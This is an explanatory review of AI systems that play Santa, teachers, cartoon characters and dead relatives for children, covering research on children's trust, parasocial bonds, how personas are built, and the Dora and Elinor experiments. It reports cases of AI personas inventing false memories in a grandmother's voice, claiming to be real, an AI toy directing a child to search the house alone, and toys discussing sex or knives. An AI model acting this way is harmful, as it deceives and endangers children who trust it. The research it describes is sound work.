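# AI systems that play Santa, teachers, cartoon characters and dead relatives for children

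## What a trusted figure is to a child, and how an AI system plays one

A trusted figure is a person or character whose word a child tends to accept because of who they are. Some AI systems speak to children as a trusted figure they already know, such as Santa, a cartoon hero, a teacher or a grandmother who has died. The system's persona is the character that a company or user sets it up to play, including its name, voice, manner and backstory. A child may believe a system with such a persona more readily than a nameless chatbot. The main question about these systems is how much the persona adds to the child's trust and what good or harm follows, and research has answered only parts of it.

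Suppose a six-year-old asks three chatbots that run on the same software whether fish sleep. The plain assistant says they do, mostly with their eyes open, since most fish have no eyelids. "Santa" agrees and adds that the fish under the ice at the North Pole are dozing right now. "Grandma" agrees too and reminds the child of the goldfish they used to watch together in her kitchen, though there were no goldfish. The biology is correct in all three replies, but "Santa" also implies that he is real, and "Grandma" describes a false memory in the voice of a person the child loves.

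### Learning from other people's word

The six-year-old cannot check much of this, which is normal for her. Children can find out for themselves that ice is cold, but they depend on what others tell them, which psychologists call testimony, to learn about germs, the shape of the earth and whatever happened before they were born. Harris, Koenig and colleagues, in *Cognitive foundations of learning from testimony*, trace this habit to infancy, when babies seek information from well-informed people. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, described this line of work to the Harvard Gazette (2004) as "odd", because the dominant view in the field was that children learn by figuring things out alone. He also said that children are good at sensing how much people agree on a topic, which makes Santa easier to believe in because parents, shops and schools all vouch for him. Harris's research summary,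 *How do children learn and how much do they trust*, lists claims about the past, the future, hidden causes and extraordinary beings as hard to check. Claims about Santa, an extraordinary being, and Grandma's stories about the past both fit these categories.

Children trust some sources more than others. Researchers measure this selective trust by having two sources disagree, usually about an object the child has never seen, and recording which one the child asks or believes. But young children start out inclined to believe what they are told. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another, and they kept believing her. Other three-year-olds, who saw her put an arrow on the wrong place, quickly learned to look in the opposite one. The children were particularly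 vulnerable to spoken claims, which is how a talking persona mostly communicates.

Familiarity is probably the cue that matters most when a system imitates someone the child knows. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, showed 61 children aged three to five films of two preschool teachers, one familiar and one not, who gave different names to odd objects such as a toilet flapper. At every age the children preferred to ask the familiar teacher and to accept her answer. In further films, one of the teachers made obvious mistakes, such as calling a brush a plate. Three-year-olds still favoured their own teacher even when she got everything wrong. Four-year-olds lost their preference for her when she made the mistakes, and her mistakes affected five-year-olds more strongly still. The teachers appeared only on film, so a familiar face and voice on a screen were enough. In the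 first of the two experiments, the teacher's ratings of her closeness to each child did not predict whom the child believed, so recognition may explain much of the preference.

Corriveau, Harris and colleagues, in *Young children's trust in their mother's claims*, tested trust in the child's mother instead of a teacher. They tested 147 children at about four and again at about five. When an object was wholly unfamiliar, or an animal was half cow and half horse, the children generally believed their mother over a stranger. When an animal was three-quarters bird and the mother called it a fish, they generally sided with the stranger. Children who had been securely attached as infants showed this pattern most clearly. Those with an insecure-resistant attachment, who stay close to the mother and watch her vigilantly, relied more on her word, though only nine children were in that group. The children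 thus generally trusted what they could plainly see over what their mother said, but a chat about reindeer or Grandma's childhood gives a child nothing to check the claims against by looking.

Children also put more trust in speakers who are knowledgeable or have positive social traits. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found medium-to-large effects for both. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* describes the teacher as an authority whose claims children prefer to those of other informants. Young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable, as Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note. In *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, five-year-olds put less trust in a person's knowledge if that person was mean, whereas seven-year-olds chose whoever suited the task. In *The Quantity‐Competence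 Presumption*, children preferred speakers who had made informative statements to speakers who had made only true but uninformative ones, although nobody had shown the informative statements to be right. This preference suits chatbots especially well because they almost always have something informative to offer.

Children can also believe one adult but act on the word of another. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, 60 children heard about an Australian marsupial from a zookeeper or a motherly figure. Younger children thought the zookeeper was right about the animal, but they touched it (a stuffed toy in a crate) more readily when the motherly figure had spoken well of it. Testing only whom children believe could therefore miss part of what a Grandma persona might lead them to do.

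A real grandmother has earned a child's trust by being right about hundreds of small things, and an AI that imitates her may start with that trust. This is the best reason to expect a borrowed role to add trust, but it is an inference, because these experiments used people, not imitations of them. Children may well discount what a machine tells them, since three- and four-year-olds in *Living in a digital ecology* had a general trust in humans that they did not extend to robots and voice assistants. Psychologists also disagree about what the trust consists of. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* contrasts the common view, that children weigh evidence about a speaker's knowledge and intent, with a view that stresses interpersonal reasons for trusting the speaker. If the common view is right, children should stop trusting a persona that makes enough mistakes,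 at least from the age of four, but mistakes may matter less if the trust comes from a relationship.

### When the character can answer

A child can also feel close to a figure who has never addressed that child. Writing about radio, television and film in 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this and proposed the name "para-social" for the "seeming face-to-face relationship" between spectator and performer, in a passage that Reagle reproduces in *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'*. The encounter feels intimate but is "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure, felt as friendship or attachment. Both adults and children form these bonds, and researchers treat them as normal.

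Sandra Calvert of Georgetown University and her colleagues developed ways to measure young children's bonds with characters. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's literature review *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, Bradley Bond and Calvert surveyed parents of children aged up to eight and found three components: attachment, meaning the comfort and security the child draws from the character; personification, or treating the character as a person; and social realism, the belief that the character is real. Melissa Richards and Calvert later identified humanlike needs, such as the belief that the character gets hungry or sleepy. In the children's own answers, attachment went together with friendship. The measures are rough, since only about a third of parents and children in that later research named the same favourite character. They also do not directly measure trust, which Naomi Aguiar,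 in Children and Screens' *Young Children, Media Characters, and Learning*, called the "key linchpin" for the real-world consequences of these bonds.

A television character who asks a question and pauses will carry on the same way whatever the child answers, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the child has just said. Researchers call this responsiveness social contingency, and it can help children learn, according to Georgetown University's report on Calvert's experiments, *Study Finds Children's Math Learning Improves by Interacting with Intelligent Characters* (2019). The child's bond with a chatbot may look much the same as the bond with a television character. Calvert's Children's Digital Media Center surveyed parents about 58 children aged three to ten who had a voice assistant at home, and again found attachment, personification and social realism, according to its *Recently Completed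 Surveys*. The sample was small, and the findings rest on parents' impressions.

The use of "parasocial" for relationships with chatbots is disputed, and *Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) argues that the word no longer fits. Banks says Horton and Wohl's term describes the structure of an exchange, and that no part of the description matches a conversation with a chatbot, because both sides take turns, each turn depends on the last, neither side alone controls the course, and the relationship can develop. In response to the objection that the machine only simulates feeling, Banks replies that people also project inner lives onto dogs, and nobody calls those bonds parasocial.

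The structural point is sound, but it fits personas for children less well than it fits the general case. A child who meets an AI version of a film character already has a bond with that character, formed when the character could not answer, and the conversation builds on it. Banks also answers the charge of fiction by citing research in which people close to chatbots know they are dealing with a machine, but a five-year-old talking to an AI Santa may not know this.

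*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) gives a small example of how a responsive character can affect children even without a famous name. Two children, aged five and six, called an AI stuffed toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed. When its battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. This is one family's experience, and there is little systematic evidence to compare it with. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that in a Digital Wellness Lab review of more than 30 policy documents on children and AI, only about 5% of the material dealt with relationships and attachment.

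### What children understand at different ages

No birthday marks the point at which children see through an AI character, and the bands below overlap.

Children of about three to five pretend readily, but they are poorly equipped to judge whether a talking machine really is the person or character it plays. Children and Screens' *Are You Real?* notes that younger children find it harder to grasp that AI characters are fictional. In one home study described by the Digital Wellness Lab, 11 of 18 five- and six-year-olds said a smart speaker was alive because it could talk or sounded like a person.

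The findings for children between six and eight are more mixed. The same review describes a possible shift at around seven, as children get better at telling fantasy from reality, but stresses that nobody has found a clear cut-off. In another experiment it covers, 93% of six- to ten-year-olds thought a digital assistant was smart and 65% thought it could be a friend, yet 83% said it was all right to sell it. The younger ones more often wanted its company when they were lonely. A child of this age may still be working out whether Santa exists, and a Santa who knows her name gives her evidence that he does.

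From nine to twelve, children are more likely to test a machine's intelligence than to credit it with feelings. Their attachments increasingly include real people. *Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* (Tolbert and Drogos, 2019) surveyed 161 children of this age and found that they formed friendship-like bonds with video personalities. The bonds were stronger when the child thought the YouTuber was funny and, depending on the child's gender, popular, successful or attractive. An AI imitating a celebrity would appeal to children this age more than one imitating Santa.

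Teenagers of 13 to 17 generally know that a chatbot is software. Roughly three-quarters of them have tried AI companions, and about a third use them for social relationships. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowing a chatbot is software does not prevent a bond. In the study, people who already used companion chatbots (chatbots built for continuing personal or emotional conversation) talked once a week to a generic one. By the third week, their view of it was converging on their view of their own companion. The participants were not a sample of teenagers, so the result applies to teenagers only by analogy. Still, the risk for this age group is less that they will mistake the persona for a person than that they will come to care about it while knowing it is software.

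### How a persona is made

Building one no longer takes much skill. The usual parts are these.

1. A language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it and repeats. Further training makes it behave like a helpful assistant.
2. Written instructions, which the child normally never sees. They might state that the character is Santa, that he is jolly and patient, and that he must not promise particular presents. For Grandma, a relative might add family names, favourite sayings and old letters.
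3. A voice. One program turns the child's speech into text and another reads the reply aloud. The voice may be a stock one, an actor's, or a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person from a recording.
4. Stored memory. Software saves notes from earlier conversations, such as a pet's name or a bad day at school, and puts the relevant ones in front of the model next time. The model itself usually stays the same.
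5. Filters, often smaller models, which check the child's message, the draft reply or both, and block or replace what breaks the rules.

When the child asks about fish, the model receives the instructions, the saved notes, the conversation so far and the new question as one long text, and produces a likely continuation. The role influences each reply, but the model isn't guaranteed to stay in it. In a long conversation, the opening instructions can have less influence, or be dropped if the text grows longer than the model can process. If a child insists on another game, the model can go along with it. It can also return to the assistant behavior it was trained on and, while playing Santa, offer to help with a spreadsheet.

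The goldfish came about in the opposite way, while the model was firmly in character. The instructions described an affectionate grandmother who liked to reminisce, but they did not list her pets. Such a woman might plausibly mention a shared goldfish, and the model had no record of her life to check this against. A builder can instruct the system to admit ignorance instead, but a grandmother who keeps saying she has no information about that is not very convincing. Filters are unlikely to catch an imaginary goldfish, because they screen for sexual, violent or otherwise dangerous material.

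### Fictional characters, role-holders and real people

The figures that AI systems play for children fall into three kinds, and a false statement means something different in each.

Santa and cartoon heroes are fictional, so they have no real opinions for an AI system to misquote. A parent or the cartoon's owner can say only whether a reply suits the character. The important falsehood is the character's claim to exist, which many families also make. Unlike earlier Santas, an AI Santa can answer a child at any hour, in private, on subjects the parents never discussed with it.

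Children and parents trust people in roles such as teacher and therapist because of their training, and because a school or licensing board can remove those who do harm. An AI persona called "therapist" has the authority of the title without the qualifications. Its errors come from a lack of competence, and a child would struggle to spot them.

A grandparent or a celebrity is a real person, so the system can get their opinions and past wrong. Imitating them also raises issues of consent, both for the person and for their family. A system that imitates a dead person from recordings or writings is called a deadbot, and the only person who could have corrected it with full authority is no longer alive.

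Some personas belong to more than one kind. An actor's voice can make a cartoon character familiar in the way a real person is. A clone of the child's own teacher would combine a teacher's standing with a voice the child hears every day. The three-year-olds who watched Corriveau and Harris's films kept trusting their familiar teacher even after the teacher had called a brush a plate.

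## Whether young children trust a voice assistant more than a teacher

Children in Corriveau and Harris's experiments chose between two teachers, but in newer experiments one of the two sources is a machine. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that children aged four to six would rather take a science question to Alexa, Siri or Google than to a teacher at their school, and that they also preferred the assistant's explanations. If children already prefer an assistant with little persona beyond a name and a voice, a borrowed persona may add little trust, at least on questions of fact. But the teacher in this experiment was at a disadvantage, so the result is weaker than it first looks.

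### Asking and endorsing

Haber and colleagues tested 310 children in the United States over Zoom. In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child. In the second, 167 chose between a voice assistant and a teacher. The experimenter first showed pictures of Alexa, Siri and Google Home, asked which one the child knew the most about, and used that one for the rest of the session. The experimenter also used a picture for the other child or the teacher, described as a child "like you" or a teacher "who teaches in your school".

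The questions were about why planes fly, why lights turn on, how fish breathe, why it rains and why plants grow. Each topic had an "ask" trial, in which the experimenter asked which source the child would go to for the answer, and an "endorse" trial, in which the experimenter read out an explanation from each source and asked which one the child liked. Haber and colleagues treat endorsing as a measure of trust, though a child could like an explanation without being sure it is true.

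One of the two explanations was always circular, meaning it repeated what the question already said. For example, "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet" is circular, while the noncircular explanation was that clouds fill with water and get too heavy. For about half the children, the assistant gave the noncircular explanation on all five topics, and for the rest the teacher or the other child did. A child who chose the assistant on at least three of the five topics counted as preferring it. This scoring treats a child who chose the assistant three times the same as one who chose it every time.

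In both experiments, more children preferred the assistant than chance would explain, both when choosing which source to ask and when choosing whose answer to endorse. Haber and colleagues report the significance tests but not how many children preferred each source. The test results imply that at least about 63% of the children preferred the assistant to the teacher, and at least about 60% preferred it to another child. The real shares could be much higher.

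In the teacher experiment, 35% of the children mostly explained whom they would ask by saying that the source knew the answer, but only 10% mostly gave this reason when explaining whose answer they endorsed. One child said of an assistant, "She's more smarter than five billion teachers." Nearly half the children did not know why they had chosen as they did or gave an answer that made no sense. This is normal at their age, but it makes it hard to say what the preference is based on.

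### Did children notice the bad explanations?

Haber and colleagues conclude that children "seem to ignore explanation quality" when the explanation comes from an assistant. This mostly fits the results of the first experiment, where children rated the assistant's explanations as good whether or not they were circular. They also thought the assistant was better than the other child at answering science questions, regardless of which one had explained things properly.

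The teacher experiment does not fit so well. When the assistant had given the better explanations, children said it was better than the teacher at answering science questions. When the teacher had given them, the children's answers did not differ from chance. Significantly more of the children who mostly endorsed the assistant came from the group in which it had given the better explanations, so the quality of the explanations did matter, even to children who preferred the assistant.

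Haber and colleagues' method of testing for this effect also has a problem. They take the children who preferred the assistant and count how many came from each group, then do the same for those who preferred the teacher. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70 of the 80 children who heard the assistant explain well preferred the assistant, as did 57 of the 87 who heard the teacher explain well. Support for the assistant is much lower in the second group, at 66% compared with 88%. But the children who preferred the assistant split 70 to 57, which could easily be chance, while those who preferred the teacher split 10 to 30, which probably isn't. This would make it look as if children ignored how well the assistant explained things but paid close attention to how well the teacher did. With only two sources, though, a child who moves towards a teacher who explains well also moves away from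 an assistant that explains badly. Comparing the two groups directly would avoid the problem, but the paper does not include that comparison.

Children's answers to separate questions about each source are better evidence for the claim. They rated the assistant's circular explanations as good more often than not, while their ratings of the teacher's circular explanations were at chance. This suggests that they were more lenient with the assistant, but it doesn't show that they ignored what it said.

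Haber and colleagues also report that six-year-olds favored the teacher more than four-year-olds did, both when choosing whom to ask and when choosing whose answer to endorse, but this may be a mistake. Their table compares the ages with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Both confidence intervals include 1 (0.34 to 1.70 for asking and 0.35 to 2.09 for endorsing), so neither difference should count as significant. The endorsing figures are also identical to those for six-year-olds in the first experiment, which looks like a copying error. An earlier study that Haber and colleagues cite found the opposite trend, with children increasingly endorsing Google over a teacher between ages four and eight.

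### An unfamiliar teacher

The children knew the assistant, but the teacher was a stranger in a picture, without the familiarity that won children's trust in Corriveau and Harris's films. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They add that the experimenter had introduced the devices at the start, so the children may have guessed that the study was about voice assistants and felt they ought to choose them.

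The children also never heard Alexa speak or respond to them, because the experimenter read every explanation aloud. The experiment therefore measured something closer to the reputation of Alexa's name. That reputation evidently matters a lot to young children, but a persona influences them largely through its voice and replies.

The questions were also factual, which suited a machine. Other research suggests that children use voice assistants more for factual information than for personal matters, and Haber and colleagues say that the preference might not appear if the questions were social. Even on factual questions, children can prefer to ask a device without being more likely to believe it. Haber and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 30 five- and six-year-olds preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals, but were no more likely to endorse its answers than a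 person's.

Some of the children's reasons, such as "Because my teacher loves me so much," hint at how a closer relationship might affect whom they choose to ask. Only six of the 167 children mostly gave reasons like love or kindness, but few children would say that a teacher they had never met loves them.

The experiment did not include an AI system playing a teacher, so it cannot show how children would treat one. If children think that Alexa knows more science than a teacher, they might trust a chatbot less when it presents itself as a teacher than when it is a plain assistant. Or they might trust it more, if they think it has both a machine's knowledge and a teacher's care.

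### What robots show

Before today's chatbots, researchers comparing machines with people often used small humanoid robots with prepared lines. In a 2024 experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 111 children aged three to six watched videos of a robot and a human naming objects. When only one of them had named familiar objects correctly, children preferred that speaker's names for new objects. When both had been right, children tended to prefer the robot. They also thought a human who made mistakes did so on purpose, but did not think this of a robot.

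Very young children may still be more forgiving of people than of machines. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The younger children trusted the inaccurate adult more than the inaccurate robot. A small child who takes an AI grandmother for a real person might therefore keep believing her after mistakes that would make the child distrust a robot. This is a guess, because the robots in the study did not pretend to be people.

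Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, measured children's trust through a game. In it, 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine played once with a human and once with a robot that talked, pointed and looked at them. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed right at first, then wrong, then right again. The researchers measured how long the child took to start following the partner's guesses, to stop, and to start again.

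The children trusted the robot about as much as the human. Age differences appeared only after the researchers accounted for how well each child understood that other people can have false beliefs. Three-year-olds then trusted the human more, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. The children generally thought the robot perceived and knew less than the human, but they still followed its guesses. Telling a child that a persona has no mind may therefore change how the child describes it more than how the child behaves toward it.

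*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) comes closest of these experiments to testing the effect of a persona. Six- to nine-year-olds saw pictures of robots that were identical except for colour, each with a different description. One robot could remember things and make choices, another could feel love and tell nice from mean, and a third could get hungry and feel pain. A control robot could do none of this. In the second of the paper's three studies, which stated what each robot could and could not do, children rated how much they wanted to learn from each on a scale from 0 to 3. The thinking robot averaged 2.02, about twice the control's 0.99. The feeling robot averaged 1.62 and the robot with bodily sensations 1.51.

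Children thought the feeling robot was the nicest, but this did not make them believe it about facts. In the last study, two robots gave different made-up names for the same object. From about seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name over the feeling robot's more often than expected by chance. They showed no preference between the two when choosing whose generosity to copy. If the same holds for chatbots, a warm persona would increase a child's liking for the chatbot more than the child's belief in its factual claims.

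Children under seven and a half showed no clear preference for either robot's word, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ages at which children are most likely to believe in Santa. The descriptions also listed abilities, such as feeling love, but did not identify the robot as anyone, so the experiment did not test whether children would trust a robot presented as their grandmother.

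Other researchers have varied a robot's role and measured how well children perform. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which children solved a tangram puzzle better with a robot cast as a peer than with one cast as a tutor. In groups, robots seemed to do better as a teacher or a teacher's assistant. *My Unconditional Homework Buddy* (2023) summarises research in which a peer robot supported learning and engagement best, while children showed more emotion with a robot they taught. A robot's role affects how children work with it, but a child may solve a puzzle better with a peer and still believe the tutor when the two disagree.

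### What older children judge by

Older children can explain what makes a chatbot trustworthy, and persona is only part of their answer. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 students aged about eight to 18 build their own chatbots. The students gave each chatbot a character, a purpose and rules, and set how confident, formal, assertive and open about its limits it should be. The software sometimes gave false replies without telling the students, especially when their instructions were vague, so that they would encounter plausible errors.

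The researchers identified seven grounds for trust from interviews and worksheets with the 10- to 18-year-olds: the chatbot's persona and tone, the style of its replies, the limits on what it may do, its sources, its purpose, the user's own ability to test it, and how it handles errors. Students mentioned the style of the replies and the limits most often. They thought a rude character was less trustworthy and a warm or professional one more so, but they also thought the character should suit the job, so a maths tutor should not sound like a gaming companion.

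Some of the middle-school students (aged 10 to 13) considered a chatbot trustworthy if it did what it was designed to do, even if that meant giving false information. The students built 34 chatbots around hobbies, 10 of which were supposed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well", although one was designed to mislead. By this standard, a chatbot that plays Santa and insists it lives at the North Pole is trustworthy because it is playing its role as intended. The researchers suggest teaching children the difference between a chatbot that behaves as its designer intended and one whose information deserves belief.

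The youngest students did not give interviews, but one of their teachers described a class discussion of a chatbot based on a story the class had shared. A child explained that they could not trust the chatbot because he had eaten a whole picnic, including chocolate cake. This is only one anecdote, but it is a direct example of a persona's backstory affecting trust. The child seems to have judged the chatbot as a story character rather than as a source of information.

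The younger students also made their chatbots sound more confident, while the high-school students made theirs more open about their limits. Ozturk and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the age groups attended different programmes and had different lessons. Younger children can also be sceptical of machines. In Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with a human or a robot that gave right answers and then wrong ones. According to Ozturk and colleagues' summary, school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were.

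Older teenagers in Shanghai seem to base their trust in a chatbot mainly on whether it is good at schoolwork. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 secondary pupils and interviewed 15 of them, aged 16 to 19. One said that if a chatbot contradicted an answer they were unsure about, they would definitely believe the chatbot. Another objected to saying that a chatbot "tries its best", because this sounded too human. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but few gave up on chatbots, and many blamed the way they had asked. These pupils used chatbots mostly for study, with encouragement from their parents and teachers, so teenagers who talk to a favourite character every night might give very different answers.

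Younger adolescents trust a chatbot slightly more when its manner is warmer. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American 11- to 15-year-olds two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen, and the other gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. On a five-point scale, the warm chatbot scored 3.95 for trust and the neutral one 3.64. The gap in emotional closeness was more than twice as large (3.62 against 2.83). Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others.

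The 0.31-point difference can't be attributed to a persona, because neither chatbot claimed to be anyone in particular and the two conversations differed in warmth, wording and whether the chatbot brought up its lack of feelings. The adolescents also read the conversations rather than taking part in them. Still, the pattern resembles the one with the feeling robot, in that warmth increased closeness more than it increased trust.

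### An experiment that changes only the persona

None of these studies changes only who the AI system claims to be while keeping the system and its answers the same, and such an experiment may not exist yet. Without it, nobody can say how much of a child's trust in an AI Santa comes from the Santa persona and how much comes from the system speaking fluently and answering every question.

The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could divide children aged four to eight at random into four groups and give each group the same recorded answers, word for word:

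1. A plain assistant gives the answers in a stock voice.
2. An invented character, with a name and a friendly backstory, gives them in the same voice.
3. The system introduces itself as the child's own teacher, still in the stock voice.
4. The system introduces itself as the teacher and speaks in a clone of her voice, with her permission.

Each group adds one thing to the group before it. If children trust the invented character as much as the teacher, they are responding to the presence of a character, and its identity matters little. A rise in trust from the second group to the third would be the effect of the borrowed identity, and a rise from the third to the fourth would be the effect of the voice. Separating these effects is useful because a persona combines several cues. An AI grandmother could seem knowledgeable, familiar, kind and older, and *Retrospective inferences in selective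 trust* lists being older among the cues that sway children from the age of four.

To measure selective trust, researchers would have a second source contradict the system about the names of odd objects. The child should also have to act on the answer, for instance by choosing which of two boxes to open, since children can believe one adult and follow another. Some questions should be about people and feelings, where a plain assistant has less of a reputation. The researchers would then have the system make obvious mistakes and repeat the test. The most worrying result would be children forgiving the teacher persona more than the plain assistant, because it would mean that playing a teacher helps a system keep children's trust after it has been wrong.

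Testing whether children trust a voice assistant more when it plays a teacher would take many children. If 50% believed the plain assistant and 65% the teacher persona, researchers would need about 170 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one choice per child. Four groups would take about 680 children, more than twice as many as Haber and colleagues tested, although several choices per child would reduce the number. Parents would have to agree, and the researchers would have to tell the children afterwards who had really been speaking. The test seems acceptable with a living teacher and made-up names for odd objects. It would be much harder to justify in the voice of a child's dead grandmother, because the persona would have to tell the child things that are false.

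## Cartoon characters that answer back: Dora, Elinor and talking toys

Experiments with cartoon characters are the best evidence that a character who talks with children can help them, though they have tested only parts of what a persona adds. Children practised sums with Dora the Explorer or discussed science with Elinor, a cartoon rabbit, and those who got real replies learned somewhat more than those who did not. Dora and Elinor both kept to a prepared lesson, but many talking toys now on sale make up their replies. Adults who tested these toys found that some would talk about sex or say where to find knives.

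### Adding one with Dora

In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues built a game that teaches children the "add one" rule, that adding one to a number gives the next number. Dora, the heroine of a Nickelodeon series, is shopping for her cousin's birthday party. Three balloons come down a conveyor belt, then one more, and Dora asks what three and one make. If the child gets it wrong, the balloons come again more slowly, and then one at a time while Dora counts along. If the child still can't answer, Dora's monkey friend Boots gives the answer.

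In the game, a researcher hidden behind a screen, rather than an AI, listened to the child and picked Dora's replies from a fixed menu, a method known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. The results therefore show what a character could achieve when a person interprets the child's speech, and software might do worse.

Calvert and colleagues ran three studies with 217 children, whose average age was just under five. Almost all the children came from college-educated families around Washington, D.C. The main analyses left out those who got every sum right the first time, because they already knew the rule.

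The first study asked 50 children how they felt about Dora, including whether they believed what she told them. Children reached the right answer almost six seconds sooner for each extra point of closeness on a five-point scale. Those who answered more of her maths questions, rightly or wrongly, were also faster. Both findings are correlations, and children who feel close to Dora may, for instance, watch more educational television and already know more about numbers. The link with answering is also partly a result of how speed was measured, because the clock ran until the child solved the sum, which a silent child could not do. The link with closeness appeared again among 57 children who played with a responsive Dora in the later studies, at about three and a half seconds per point.

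In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 94 children to play either with Dora or with a version in which an unseen woman read almost the same script. Both versions responded to what the child said, and children solved the sums equally quickly in each during the game. Afterwards, an experimenter put real stickers and crayons into a bag and asked similar sums, from one plus one up to four plus one. On average, children who had played with Dora solved about half a problem more than the others.

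That difference of half a problem is the paper's only randomised evidence that Dora herself helped, and it is weak. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Any friendly cartoon might have done as well, since the version without Dora had no other cartoon characters and no group played with a character they had never seen before.

An earlier experiment that Calvert and colleagues describe did make that comparison, with toddlers and without any conversation. The toddlers learned to order objects by size better from a video of Elmo, whom they knew, than from the same lesson given by DoDo, a character they did not know. In two other experiments, toddlers who played for three months with a new character, as a puppet or an interactive toy, then learned more from it on screen than toddlers who had never met it. Those who looked after the toy most tenderly learned the most.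 Familiarity does seem to help, and toddlers can become familiar with a new character by playing with it for a few months.

In the third study, about half of 73 children played with a Dora who responded to them, and the rest played with a Dora who carried on regardless, as she does on television. Children with the responsive Dora answered an average of 0.68 more problems correctly with the real objects. This evidence (p = 0.008) is stronger than the second study's, but the responsive Dora also corrected mistakes and gave children more attempts. Her game lasted nearly ten minutes, compared with about seven for the other. The benefit could come from feeling heard or from getting more teaching.

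Calvert and colleagues suspect that talking about maths helped children learn. Children answered 92% of the responsive Dora's maths questions and 70% of the other Dora's, and this difference statistically accounted for over a third of the gain. The researchers did not control how much each child talked, so the link between talking and learning is again a correlation. Small talk, such as naming a favourite colour of balloon, had no measurable effect on learning in any of the studies. Children evidently noticed the replies, though, and one exclaimed, "She's talking to me!"

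### Elinor, with real speech recognition

*Elinor Wonders Why* is a PBS KIDS series about a young rabbit who investigates everyday science. In *Elinor's Talking to Me!*, Xu, Vigil and colleagues (2022) describe adapting three episodes with PBS KIDS so that software, rather than a hidden researcher, could handle the conversation. In a first trial, children who talked with Elinor did better on a science test immediately afterwards than children who watched the ordinary broadcast. The trial did not show whether her questions or her replies had helped.

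A larger trial separated the two. Xu, He and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance. The 246 children had an average age of six, attended a charter school in the western United States and were nearly all Hispanic. They watched two 11-minute episodes, one about building a fast cardboard car and the other about why snakes shed their skin. The researchers assigned each child at random to one of three versions:

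- 86 children watched the broadcast episodes, in which Elinor does not ask viewers anything.
- 79 watched a version in which Elinor asked about ten questions an episode, waited ten seconds and gave a generic reply.
- 81 watched a version in which she asked the same questions and responded to their answers.

The test had 45 points, some for remembering what happened and some for applying the ideas to new situations. Average scores were 25.1 for the broadcast, 26.9 for generic replies and 28.4 for real ones. After adjusting for age, language and earlier science knowledge, the children who got real replies scored 0.32 standard deviations (roughly 2.7 points) above those who saw the broadcast and 0.16 above those who got generic replies. About half the benefit therefore came from Elinor's questions alone, a technique children's television has used for decades.

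The extra benefit from real replies is uncertain. It was barely significant (p = 0.046), and p rose to 0.06 when the researchers put back four very low-scoring children they had excluded. If the true difference is 0.16, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time. The evidence for an advantage over the broadcast version is much stronger, and that advantage appeared in both remembering and applying the ideas.

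Dora's replies made a bigger difference than Elinor's, at roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, judging from the paper's test statistics. But the two figures don't show that a human listener is better than software, because the unresponsive Dora gave children no feedback, while the unresponsive Elinor gave a generic reply. The sums with stickers were also almost the same as the sums in Dora's game, whereas Elinor's test asked new questions.

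Children also answered more of the responsive Elinor's questions on the first try (78%, compared with 69% for the other Elinor). As the episodes went on, they became more likely to answer the responsive Elinor and very slightly less likely to answer the other. Well-timed replies may explain much of this. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which children answered 35% of Mickey Mouse's questions when he praised them after a fixed ten-second wait, and 73% when a hidden researcher triggered his praise as soon as they finished speaking.

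Neither Elinor trial tested whether the replies made children trust her more. *AI and the Developing Child*, a conference paper from April 2026, used the same three kinds of Elinor episode with 240 children aged three to six and measured trust, enjoyment and closeness as well as comprehension. The children who could converse with Elinor showed "modest but consistent gains" in learning and in the social measures. The abstract gives no effect sizes and no separate result for trust, and it describes the design as quasi-experimental, which usually means assignment was not fully random. So there is some evidence that children trust a character more when she answers them, but not enough to say how much more.

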